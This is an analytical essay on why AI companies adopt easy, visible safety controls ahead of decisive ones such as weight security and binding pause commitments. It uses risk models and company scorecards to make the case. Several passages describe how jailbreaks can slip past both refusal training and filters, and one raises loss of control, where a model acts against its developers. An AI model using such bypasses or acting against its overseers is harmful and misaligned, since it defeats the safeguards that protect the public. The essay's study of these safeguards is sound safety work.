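# Why safety effort flows toward easy controls and away from the decisive ones

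## What makes a safety control easy, and what makes it decisive

A safety control is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, whether technical (a filter on a chatbot's answers), procedural (a test before release) or organisational (a committee with a veto). Companies that build advanced AI systems use many of these controls, and some take only weeks to adopt. On 26 October 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that it was developing a policy for catastrophic risks and recruiting for the team that would maintain it (OpenAI, 2023). It had published a first version by 18 December, less than eight weeks later (OpenAI, 2023).

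Other controls take years. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed more than 30 experts, described five levels of security against such theft. The highest, Security Level 5 or SL5, should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged it "currently not possible" and warned that parts of the work might take years. A non-profit task force that includes engineers from leading AI companies has since begun to draft a standard for SL5 and hopes to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, years of time and up to $1 billion. Their first draft focuses on things like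 buildings and hardware, because nobody can add those at short notice.

This contrast only compares the effort the policy and the vault require, not how much safer either makes anyone. A slow, expensive control may reduce risk very little, so how hard a control is to adopt and how much risk depends on it need separate measures.

### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists rank controls by how reliably they work. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels. Suppose a print shop produces a catalogue using solvent-based inks that give off harmful fumes. Moving the catalogue online instead would be elimination, because it removes the hazard. Switching to plant-based inks would be substitution. A ventilation hood over the press is an engineering control, since it leaves the hazard in place but keeps it away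 from the staff. Rotating workers so that nobody spends all day at the press is an administrative control. The lowest level is personal protective equipment, such as a respirator.

The order reflects how much each level depends on what people do. Plant-based ink protects everyone in the building, even those who are careless or tired. A respirator protects only the person wearing it, and only if it is fitted properly every time. A rota works only if the supervisor keeps to it, even in a busy week. NIOSH ranks the top three levels above the others because they control exposures "without significant human interaction", whereas administrative controls and protective equipment need continual effort from workers and supervisors.

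Protective equipment can seem cheap but become expensive over the years, particularly when many workers use it daily. Engineering controls tend to cost more at the start and less afterwards. Elimination and substitution can be the hardest changes to make to an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest while someone is still designing it. The SL5 draft is based on the same reasoning about timing. A company can specify a shielded building before it builds, or press a chip maker for security features before the chip's design is settled, but later it has to work around what it bought.

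Several writers have applied this ranking to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts a three-step version from international standards: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses two steps, eliminating hazards where possible and reducing the risk from the rest. It gives harmful output as an example of a hazard that developers have not managed to eliminate. Developers train models on human preferences so that they behave acceptably, but users still find prompts that get around the training (jailbreaks), so developers add guardrails.

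On the five-level scale, deciding not to train a dangerous model would count as elimination, and releasing a weaker model instead would count as substitution. A physical limit on how fast data can leave the room that holds the weights is a strong engineering control, because it still slows a thief after the software defences and the staff have failed. A rule about who may open that room is an administrative control. Printed advice to users on responsible use belongs near the bottom.

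The analogy has two weaknesses. First, solvent fumes behave the same way every day, so a hood that works in January will probably work in June. Attackers study an AI filter and find new methods, so it can look like an engineering control and still become less effective over time. Second, the hierarchy ranks types of control by their general reliability, not by how much a particular control matters in a particular place. A respirator is on the lowest level, but it matters most to someone in a room already full of gas.

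### What a frontier safety framework is

AI companies set out many of their controls in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and says it was the first major AI company to publish such a framework. It modeled the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. The first version set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model, and required stricter safeguards at each one. Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model becomes able to help people make biological weapons, then stronger protection against misuse and theft must be in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within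 a few months.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) spread the format in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in an international review of AI safety that most such risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had started to write parts of it into law.

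Under a typical framework, the company first describes a way in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe and derives a threshold from it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for instance, was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic technical background. The company then tests its models against the threshold. When a model comes close, the framework calls for tighter weight security and for deployment safeguards such as filters and access limits. Many frameworks also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready.

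A single document can contain controls of very different difficulty. It takes an afternoon to write that the model weights will be secure, but securing them may require a new building. Publishing the commitment does not by itself reduce the risk of theft.

### Five attributes of an easy control

An easy control is cheap, quick, visible to outsiders and reversible, and it takes no decision out of management's hands.

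How easy a control is depends on how much productivity and convenience it sacrifices, as well as how much money it requires. Experts told RAND that the higher security levels demand large sacrifices of both productivity and convenience. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without cutting the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. Speed also matters, as the contrast between the eight-week policy and the years-long security programme shows.

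Unlike the other attributes, visibility increases a control's benefit to the company without reducing the work involved. Customers, journalists and regulators can read a published policy, and the company gets credit for it. Good weight security earns less of that credit, partly because it requires some secrecy. RAND's measures for the fourth security level and above include treating details of the organisation's protective system as sensitive.

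Reversibility is how easily a control can be undone. Anthropic's policy started as version 1.0 in September 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The company can revise the policy whenever it has reason to, for better or worse, but it cannot revise a finished data centre in the same way.

A control's effect on authority is perhaps the attribute that is hardest to see in a budget. The fourth level in RAND's scheme calls for a security team with the power to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want, and for the organisation to put leak prevention ahead of its other goals. Neither requires much equipment, but an executive who accepts them gives up the final decision on some launches, and may find that harder than paying for a building.

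A control can score well on some attributes and badly on others. A pause commitment is easy to write and visible to everyone, but enormously expensive for a company to honour. Filters take work, though less than top-level weight security. Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which detect and block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons, and activated the associated safeguards in May 2025. It reports that it did this alone and "at reasonable costs", but doubts that any single company could do the same for the higher levels.

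### Decisive controls

Nuclear engineers have had a way of measuring how much depends on a safety feature since at least the early 1980s. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defined two quantities. Call the present risk of the plant R, the risk if a given feature is certain to fail R₁, and the risk if that feature never fails R₀. In the form that engineers commonly use,

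risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

risk reduction worth = R / R₀

Risk achievement worth measures how much risk the feature is preventing now, and Vesely and colleagues recommend using it to decide what to maintain most carefully. Risk reduction worth measures how much further risk could fall if the feature were improved. The two often differ. A cooling pump that almost never fails may have a very high achievement worth but a reduction worth barely above 1, so perfecting it would be a waste of money even though neglecting it would be disastrous.

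Here, a decisive control is one whose absence or failure would greatly increase the total risk, whatever the other controls do. The mining industry has a similar concept, the critical control. For a control already in place, being decisive is close to having a high risk achievement worth. For a control that a company has not yet built, today's risk already includes its absence, so the useful comparison is between today's risk and the risk with the control working.

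The table rates eight controls on how easy and how decisive they are. The ratings are rough judgements, since no one has measured these properties for a real AI company.

| Control | How easy | How decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Published frontier safety framework | Easy on all five attributes | Low alone; depends on what the company then does |
| Evaluation report at a model's release | Fairly easy; public, leaves the decision with management | Low, unless a bad result stops the release |
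| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Fairly easy; part of normal development | Substantial against misuse through the product, little against a thief with the weights |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | Fairly easy; removable by an update | As for refusal training |
| Finding and deleting spare copies of the weights | Cheap and quick, but invisible to outsiders | High; one unguarded copy can defeat every other protection |
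| Weight security against states | Hard on all five attributes | High for a dangerous model with secret weights |
| Binding pause condition | Easy to write, very costly to honour | High when other safeguards are not ready |
| Reviewer who can block a release | Modest cost, large effect on authority | High if the reviewer has good information and uses the power |

Deleting spare copies of a model's weights is fairly easy, yet it can be decisive. RAND describes a system with comprehensive security, except that less secure copies of the weights exist elsewhere, so the attacker steals one of those. Keeping all copies on a small number of monitored machines belongs to the second of RAND's five security levels, well within the reach of an ordinary company.

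The same case also shows that a control can be hard and expensive yet achieve almost nothing. A company could spend a fortune on an isolated vault for one copy of the model and leave another on a researcher's server. Or it could build the vault and then publish the model openly, after which, as RAND observes, securing any particular copy has no value.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how ease and decisiveness relate. Fourteen experts at a workshop scored the importance of possible AI security projects, and seven others scored the effort each would take. The paper divides average importance by average effort and by the number of existing projects plus one, and calls the result cost-effectiveness. Of 68 projects, only two were in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: protocols for auditing the security of AI companies,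 and a risk management framework for AI agents. Two random lists of ten from the 68 would share about 1.5 projects on average. The overlap is close to chance even though importance counts toward both rankings, so the important projects probably tend to take more effort or to be ones that others are already pursuing.

A public hub of security documents had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, but an importance score of only 8.75 on a scale from −10 to 100. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running, scored 42.73 on importance and 0.02 on cost-effectiveness. Auditing protocols did well on both, scoring 36.83 on importance and 1.74 on cost-effectiveness.

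These figures come from small panels, and importance to the whole field is only a proxy for decisiveness inside one company. Some of the researchers also work for Irregular, a firm that sells security audits, although the panels supplied the scores and Gekker and colleagues disclose the interest. The scores support the modest conclusion that ease and decisiveness are different properties, and that ranking controls by one will be a poor guide to the other.

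It is also harder to tell which controls are decisive than which are easy. RAND's experts agreed more readily on which measures belong at each security level than on which of them matter most. Some considered limits on how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights extremely useful, with little disruption to legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and damaging. A company that wants to put decisive controls first therefore has to argue about which ones they are, though it can identify the easy ones without an expert panel.

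### Two routes to the same harm

A company can improve a useful control and remain almost as exposed as before. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose a company sells access to a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and that there are two routes to that outcome.

On the first route, somebody misuses the product. Say there is a 2% chance each year of a serious attempt. The company has trained the model to refuse, and this training fails one time in ten. A filter behind it fails one time in five. The annual risk is 2% × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04%.

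The other route is theft of the model's weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a serious attempt by a group that would use the model for the same purpose, and that the company's security fails half the time. The annual risk from theft is then 1% × 0.5 = 0.5%. The filter and refusal training don't reduce this risk, because a thief who runs the model on private machines bypasses both. The total annual risk from both routes is 0.54%.

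| Situation | Misuse | Theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.04% | 0.5% | 0.54% |
| Filter ten times better | 0.004% | 0.5% | 0.504% |
| Security fails 1 time in 10 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| No filter | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| No filter and no refusal training | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| No weight security | 0.04% | 1% | 1.04% |

A tenfold improvement in the filter would be a real engineering achievement and would look good in a product report, but it would remove only about 7% of the total risk. Cutting the security failure rate from 0.5 to 0.1 would remove about 74%. Even a perfect filter would leave a risk of 0.5%. RAND similarly argues that, when protecting weights from theft, further investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

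Filters and refusal training are decisive as a pair, and the company must keep both. Losing both would raise the total to 2.5%, a far larger increase than losing weight security would cause. Their joint achievement worth is therefore high, although improving them further would reduce the total only slightly. The filter's individual value depends heavily on refusal training. Losing the filter adds 0.16 percentage points while refusal training works as described, and 1.6 points when there is no refusal training. Losing weight security adds half a point in either case.

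The result also depends on how likely theft is. With these failure rates, the security improvement removes more risk than the filter improvement if the annual chance of a serious theft attempt exceeds 0.09%. Someone who believes that states have little interest in stealing the model, or could build its equal themselves, might put the chance lower, and would then be right to work on the filter. Cost also matters, because the security improvement removes about eleven times as much risk as the filter improvement. If it costs more than eleven times as much, the filter is better value, at least until the company has made the filter improvement and has to choose again.

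The 0.04% figure for misuse also assumes that the two layers fail independently. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 is correct only if the filter misses the requests that got past refusal training no more often than it misses other dangerous requests. This may well be false. A user who disguises a question about a pathogen as a harmless coding exercise could get past both layers with the same trick. If every request that gets past refusal training also gets past the filter, the filter adds no protection, even though the company's records show two layers. The misuse risk is then 2% × 0.1 = 0.2%, five times the earlier figure, and the total is 0.7%.

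Defence in depth, the safety engineers' term for using several layers of protection, looks strong mostly because the layers are assumed to fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates this with a set of imperfect safety techniques that, if they all fail independently, reduce the probability of disaster to 0.0000000001. It then raises the question of how far the failures of real techniques coincide. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models write, defend and test, cites a finding that models' errors grow more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. Many filters are language models. If a company builds its filter from the same family as the model it guards, a second or third filter of that kind may add much less protection than multiplying their failure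 rates would suggest.

Weight security has the same problem. RAND calls for two independent security layers at its third security level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth, but one insider with wide access might get through several of them at once.

Adding the risks from the two routes hardly depends on their being independent. Even if misuse struck only in years when theft did too, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall only from 0.54% to 0.5%. A shared cause that weakens both controls is more serious. Suppose a launch deadline cuts short both the filter testing and the security review, and each control then fails twice as often. Misuse rises to 0.08%, theft to 1%, and the total doubles to 1.08%.

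## What AI companies have adopted and what they have left undone

Companies are free to adopt decisive controls before easy ones. Researchers have scored the leading companies several times. None of the scorecards was designed to compare easy controls with decisive ones, but three give enough detail to make the comparison.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models by attacking them (red-teaming), protecting the weights of unreleased models, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and watermarking AI-generated images and audio. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They accepted only evidence published by the companies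 themselves by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25 of the 30, and Apple met four. The gap between individual commitments was even wider, with companies averaging 92% on watermarking and about 17% on weight security, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. One passage in the paper puts weight security at 22.9%, but that figure is correct only if Palantir, a data analytics company, received full marks, and the text lists it among the zeros. With Palantir at zero, the companies' scores total 8 of a possible 48 points, or 16.7%.

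The gap between 92% and 17% overstates the difference in effort, because some commitments did not apply to some companies. Half of the sixteen made no image or audio models, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. The other eight still averaged 84%. On weight security, by contrast, several signatories got zeros even though they developed few models of their own and so had few weights to protect. Meta also got a zero, but it publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download.

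A fairer comparison uses only the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The right-hand column averages their scores in the paper.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% |
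| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Weight security | 17% | 44% |

Without Meta, weight security would rise to 53%, still the lowest figure for any commitment that directly concerns safety, though by a much smaller margin.

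The better evidence is within individual commitments, where companies often did the easier part and left the harder part undone. All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing safety practices, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Seven could show that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to give the government non-public information. Eight companies used outside testers for red-teaming, but only two tested for every type of risk that the commitment names. Every company described what its models could do, which helps sell them, while five published safety evaluations. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, for example by making the team's assessment part of the steps before a launch.

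Each comparison covers the same sixteen companies on two parts of one promise, so differences between their businesses explain less of the gap here. Vague wording explains some of it, because the White House never said what would count as empowering a team and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, at least for weight security. Good protection requires some discretion, so from outside a well-protected company can look the same as an unprotected one. But the three indicators required very little: a secure environment for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Anthropic had disclosed that it runs an insider programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft had described restricted research environments. Wang and colleagues infer that the other companies could say more without making their weights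 easier to steal. A company may need to hide how its insider programme works, but it is hard to see why it would need to hide that the programme exists. The zeros therefore probably reflect some neglect and some discretion, in proportions that nobody outside can determine.

All this describes the end of 2024, and is best treated as a baseline.

### Missing knowledge and missing adoption

A company may lack a control because nobody yet knows how to build it, or because the company has not bothered to copy one that already exists. The two cases call for different remedies, but a low score does not distinguish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough way to tell them apart.

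Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it could hardly have done better. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than loose ones such as "we may consider". The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

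These low scores measure companies against a deliberately demanding standard that other industries took decades to reach. A company that scores 18% has not necessarily dealt with 18% of the risk.

The peer ceiling is more informative. It is the score a company would reach by adopting the best provision any competitor has for each criterion. Suppose one company scores 90% for its auditing and 10% for its analysis of threats, and another scores the reverse. Both average 50%, but either would score 90% if it adopted the other's stronger provisions. Across the twelve real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median. This gap varied a lot between the four parts of a framework.

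| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Median as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 27% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 39% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 44% |

Governance covers who makes decisions, who may challenge them and who checks them afterwards. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and most of the relevant provisions already appear in at least one AI company's framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is therefore one of adoption. Even a company that borrowed every good idea in the industry would score only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting a maximum acceptable risk and turning it into measurable thresholds. Companies may have no mature methods to adopt in this area and may need to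 develop new ones.

The four parts count equally toward the total. A typical company could therefore go from 18% to around 32%, nearly level with OpenAI, only by matching its peers' best governance provisions, which requires no scientific discoveries.

There are two reasons to doubt the 75%. First, SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it later scored, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. That framework belongs to G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third overall and second for governance, and which alone has the top score on a few governance criteria. Second, 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily make strong promises, because it doesn't expect to have to keep them soon.

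A simple average of the top published scores on the twenty governance criteria reproduces the 75% ceiling. Removing G42 lowers it to about 71%. Counting only the five leading companies lowers it to about 63%, which is still three times the median. The governance gap therefore remains, though perhaps a fifth of it depends on promises from companies under less pressure to keep them.

The test works less well in the other direction, because a low ceiling does not show that nobody knows how. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, a promise they could make without any new research. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that it has not already listed, yet OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated workstream for this, which a later version dropped. The ceiling would have been higher if Stelling and colleagues had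 scored the earlier framework, but the difference does not reflect any loss of knowledge.

The innovation explanation seems right for loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. The median score for measures against this was 6%, and the frameworks mostly describe research that the companies hope to do. Anthropic, for instance, commits to developing "an affirmative case" for safety but gives no plan for doing so. It is hard to blame a company for not adopting a reliable method when none exists, though one might still ask why it continues to build the models that would need one.

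A high ceiling is better evidence than a low one, but it shows only that at least one company accepted each provision. It doesn't show that a single company could adopt all of them at once, or that any of them works.

### Grades in July 2026

The most recent of the three scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute gathered public documents, news reports and results from safety benchmarks, and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

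The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge of AI companies. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another gives credit for answering the institute's survey. Six of the reviewers are academics and the seventh leads an advocacy group for AI regulation. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a panel with other views about the size of the risk might have been more generous.

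Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The leading four companies' grades varied considerably by domain.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
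| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

The top three companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which here means being prepared for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The other six all failed existential safety. This looks like the expected pattern, in which companies are further along on visible, inexpensive work than on the work that matters most. However, the existential safety grades mix the two explanations that the peer ceiling is meant to separate. Some reviewers thought that leading companies' main technical approaches, such as studying a model's internal workings, could not be enough even if done well. One wrote that "detection is not prevention." If that is correct, the low grades reflect an unsolved problem as much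 as a lack of will.

The comments on risk assessment are more useful because they concern things companies can clearly do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test for dangerous capabilities, publish much of what they find, work with outside testers and pay people who find flaws. But no company ran a human uplift trial on the model the index examined. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm, and it takes much longer than questioning the model. Almost none arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI, the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing in that order can inform the decision to sell the model, but it does not address risks inside the company before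 the testing is complete.

Three of the four indicators in the institute's governance domain concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure, so the governance grade is weak evidence about risk committees or auditors. Anthropic's B can therefore be consistent with the low governance scores that Stelling and colleagues found.

The two scorecards also share material. For the safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. Both find that thresholds are vague and audits are scarce, but these findings are not fully independent. The scorecards rank some companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described its threats more explicitly, while the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead.

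OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C, Meta's rose from a D to a D+, and Anthropic's did not change. Changes this small may mean very little, because the institute had added indicators on military use and safety incidents, and one reviewer was new. At the start of December 2026, the institute's website still listed the July edition as the latest.

### Results that do not fit

Some easy controls are uncommon. A published framework is about the easiest control, yet Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had none when the institute graded them. Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and Mistral had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one. Paying outsiders to report flaws is also cheap, public and easy to stop, but the eligible White House signatories earned only about a third of the points available for it. Secrecy cannot explain the low score, because outsiders have to know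 about a reward before they can respond to it.

The size and position of the company seem to matter here. Five of the White House signatories published safety evaluations, and all five belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The ten other companies published none. Publishing results is a small extra step for a developer that already employs a team to test its models, but a company without such a team would first have to hire one. How easy a control is therefore depends partly on the company. These results better fit a weaker version of the pattern, in which companies that do adopt safety controls tend to start with the ones that are easy for them, and some companies adopt hardly any.

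Stelling and colleagues assessed whether frameworks specify how good a safeguard must be before a more capable model can go ahead. On average, the frameworks did this better for weight security than for safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind, for example, refers to RAND's security levels, while no framework gave a measurable standard for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts. They found a similar difference in how precisely companies describe the measures themselves, with a peer ceiling of 74% for security and 40% for misuse safeguards. Both findings are the opposite of what one would expect if companies simply neglected the harder control.

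Stelling and colleagues give the most likely explanation, which is that security staff can borrow from decades of practice in protecting computers, while nobody has an equivalent tradition for chatbots. A company can also borrow a standard without paying to meet it. The 74% is Amazon's score alone, and its framework spends nearly three pages on its security infrastructure, down to the encryption standards. Microsoft came next with 49%. Both companies run very large cloud businesses and had security practices to describe before they had frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the highest overall scores, each scored 40% for both security measures and misuse measures.

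Go/no-go procedures are a harder exception to explain, because they govern the point at which a company could decide not to proceed. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 50% or more for setting out how the company makes that decision, and six of them scored 75%. This was the strongest element of decision-making in the study. It is an achievement, because a company that has to write down its reasons and name the person responsible will find it harder to launch without making a deliberate decision.

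Still, in most of the frameworks senior executives make the final decision, and bodies that could overrule them are much rarer. Having a go/no-go procedure also doesn't commit a company to halting development when safeguards fall short. On a separate criterion for a clear policy of doing so, no company scored above 50% and eight scored 25% or less. A go/no-go procedure that ends with the chief executive is fairly easy by the definition of an easy control.

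### Documents and conduct

All three scorecards rely heavily on what companies write, and Stelling and colleagues scored nothing else. They acknowledge that this could mislead, because a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. They also scored whether a process appears in a framework, not how good it is, so a company could get credit for clearly defined thresholds that are far too high.

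xAI provides an example of how little a document may guarantee. The company released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the customary report on a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of that framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had a good reason for the change. It did not publish one, so outsiders cannot tell a correction from a retreat.

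Counting promises can also hide how much they require. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, counts a sentence as a commitment even if its verb is "may" or "could". It sorts the commitments by subject, with separate categories for what a company will evaluate and what it must do if the result is bad. A framework could add commitments to the first category every year and never add any to the second.

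The institute's index comes closer to measuring conduct, because it includes benchmark results, incidents and companies' treatment of staff. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, had already described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the 2026 grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs, and recommended using them to compare suppliers' governance instead.

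Other researchers test the safeguards directly. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, launched a public ranking of the safeguards on frontier models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported a hundredfold gap between them. On a yes-or-no indicator for having safeguards, the best and worst of these companies would score the same. So some companies have adopted an easy control without making it work.

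Because the models are on sale, anyone with an account can try to get past a filter and count how often it fails. Outsiders cannot legally test weight security without the company's permission. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. Its index instead covers how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

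## How measurement draws effort toward visible safeguards

Filters are easier to test than weight security, and this may affect what AI companies do as well as how outsiders grade them. People tend to choose work whose results others will notice. A company that rewards noticeable results can therefore get less of the work it most needs.

### An engineer with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard model of this problem. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents of the plan feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure much less well than basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to pay.

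A small version of the model works for safety. Suppose an engineer divides effort between a visible safeguard, say improving a filter that already works fairly well, and a decisive one, say protecting the model's weights. Call the two amounts of effort e₁ and e₂. Each unit of effort on the filter earns the engineer a reward of b₁, in pay or promotion prospects, and each unit on security earns b₂. Effort also has a personal cost:

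cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

Because of the squared terms, each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The number k measures how much the tasks compete. If k is 0, working on the filter doesn't make security work any harder. As k approaches 1, the tasks draw on the same hours and attention.

The engineer chooses the efforts that maximise b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ minus the cost. At the best choice, the reward for slightly more effort on each task equals the extra cost of that effort:

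b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

Rearranging the second equation gives e₂ = b₂ − k·e₁. Putting this into the first and solving, then doing the same for the other task, gives

e₁ = (b₁ − k·b₂) / (1 − k²)

e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁) / (1 − k²)

A higher reward for one task therefore increases effort on that task and, if k is positive, reduces effort on the other. The table uses k = 0.5 and keeps the reward for security at 0.6.

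| Reward for filter work (b₁) | Effort on the filter (e₁) | Effort on security (e₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

When the reward is 1 for filter work and 0.6 for security work, the engineer puts seven times as much effort into the filter. Raising the filter reward to 1.2 ends the security work completely, even though the security reward stays at 0.6. A manager who looked only at the budget for security bonuses would see no change.

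Suppose a unit of security effort removes v times as much risk as a unit of filter effort. Raising the filter reward slightly adds some filter effort and removes k times that amount of security effort, so the company becomes less safe whenever k·v is greater than 1. With k = 0.5, this happens when v is greater than 2. In the invented example of misuse and theft, the security improvement removed about eleven times as much risk as the filter improvement. If the two took equal effort, a larger filter reward would increase the total risk.

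### Why the decisive task gets the weaker reward

The calculation so far simply assumes that security earns less. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference through measurement error. An employer who cannot observe effort directly has to base rewards on some measured result, which depends partly on luck. Most people dislike having their pay depend on luck and want compensation for it. The noisier the measure, the more it costs the employer to attach a strong reward to it. If the two tasks don't compete, the best reward for each, with the cost function above, is

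b = B / (1 + r·σ²)

Here B is the value to the employer of a unit of effort, r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If B is 1, a perfectly measured task should earn a reward of 1. An equally valuable task for which r·σ² is two-thirds should earn only 0.6.

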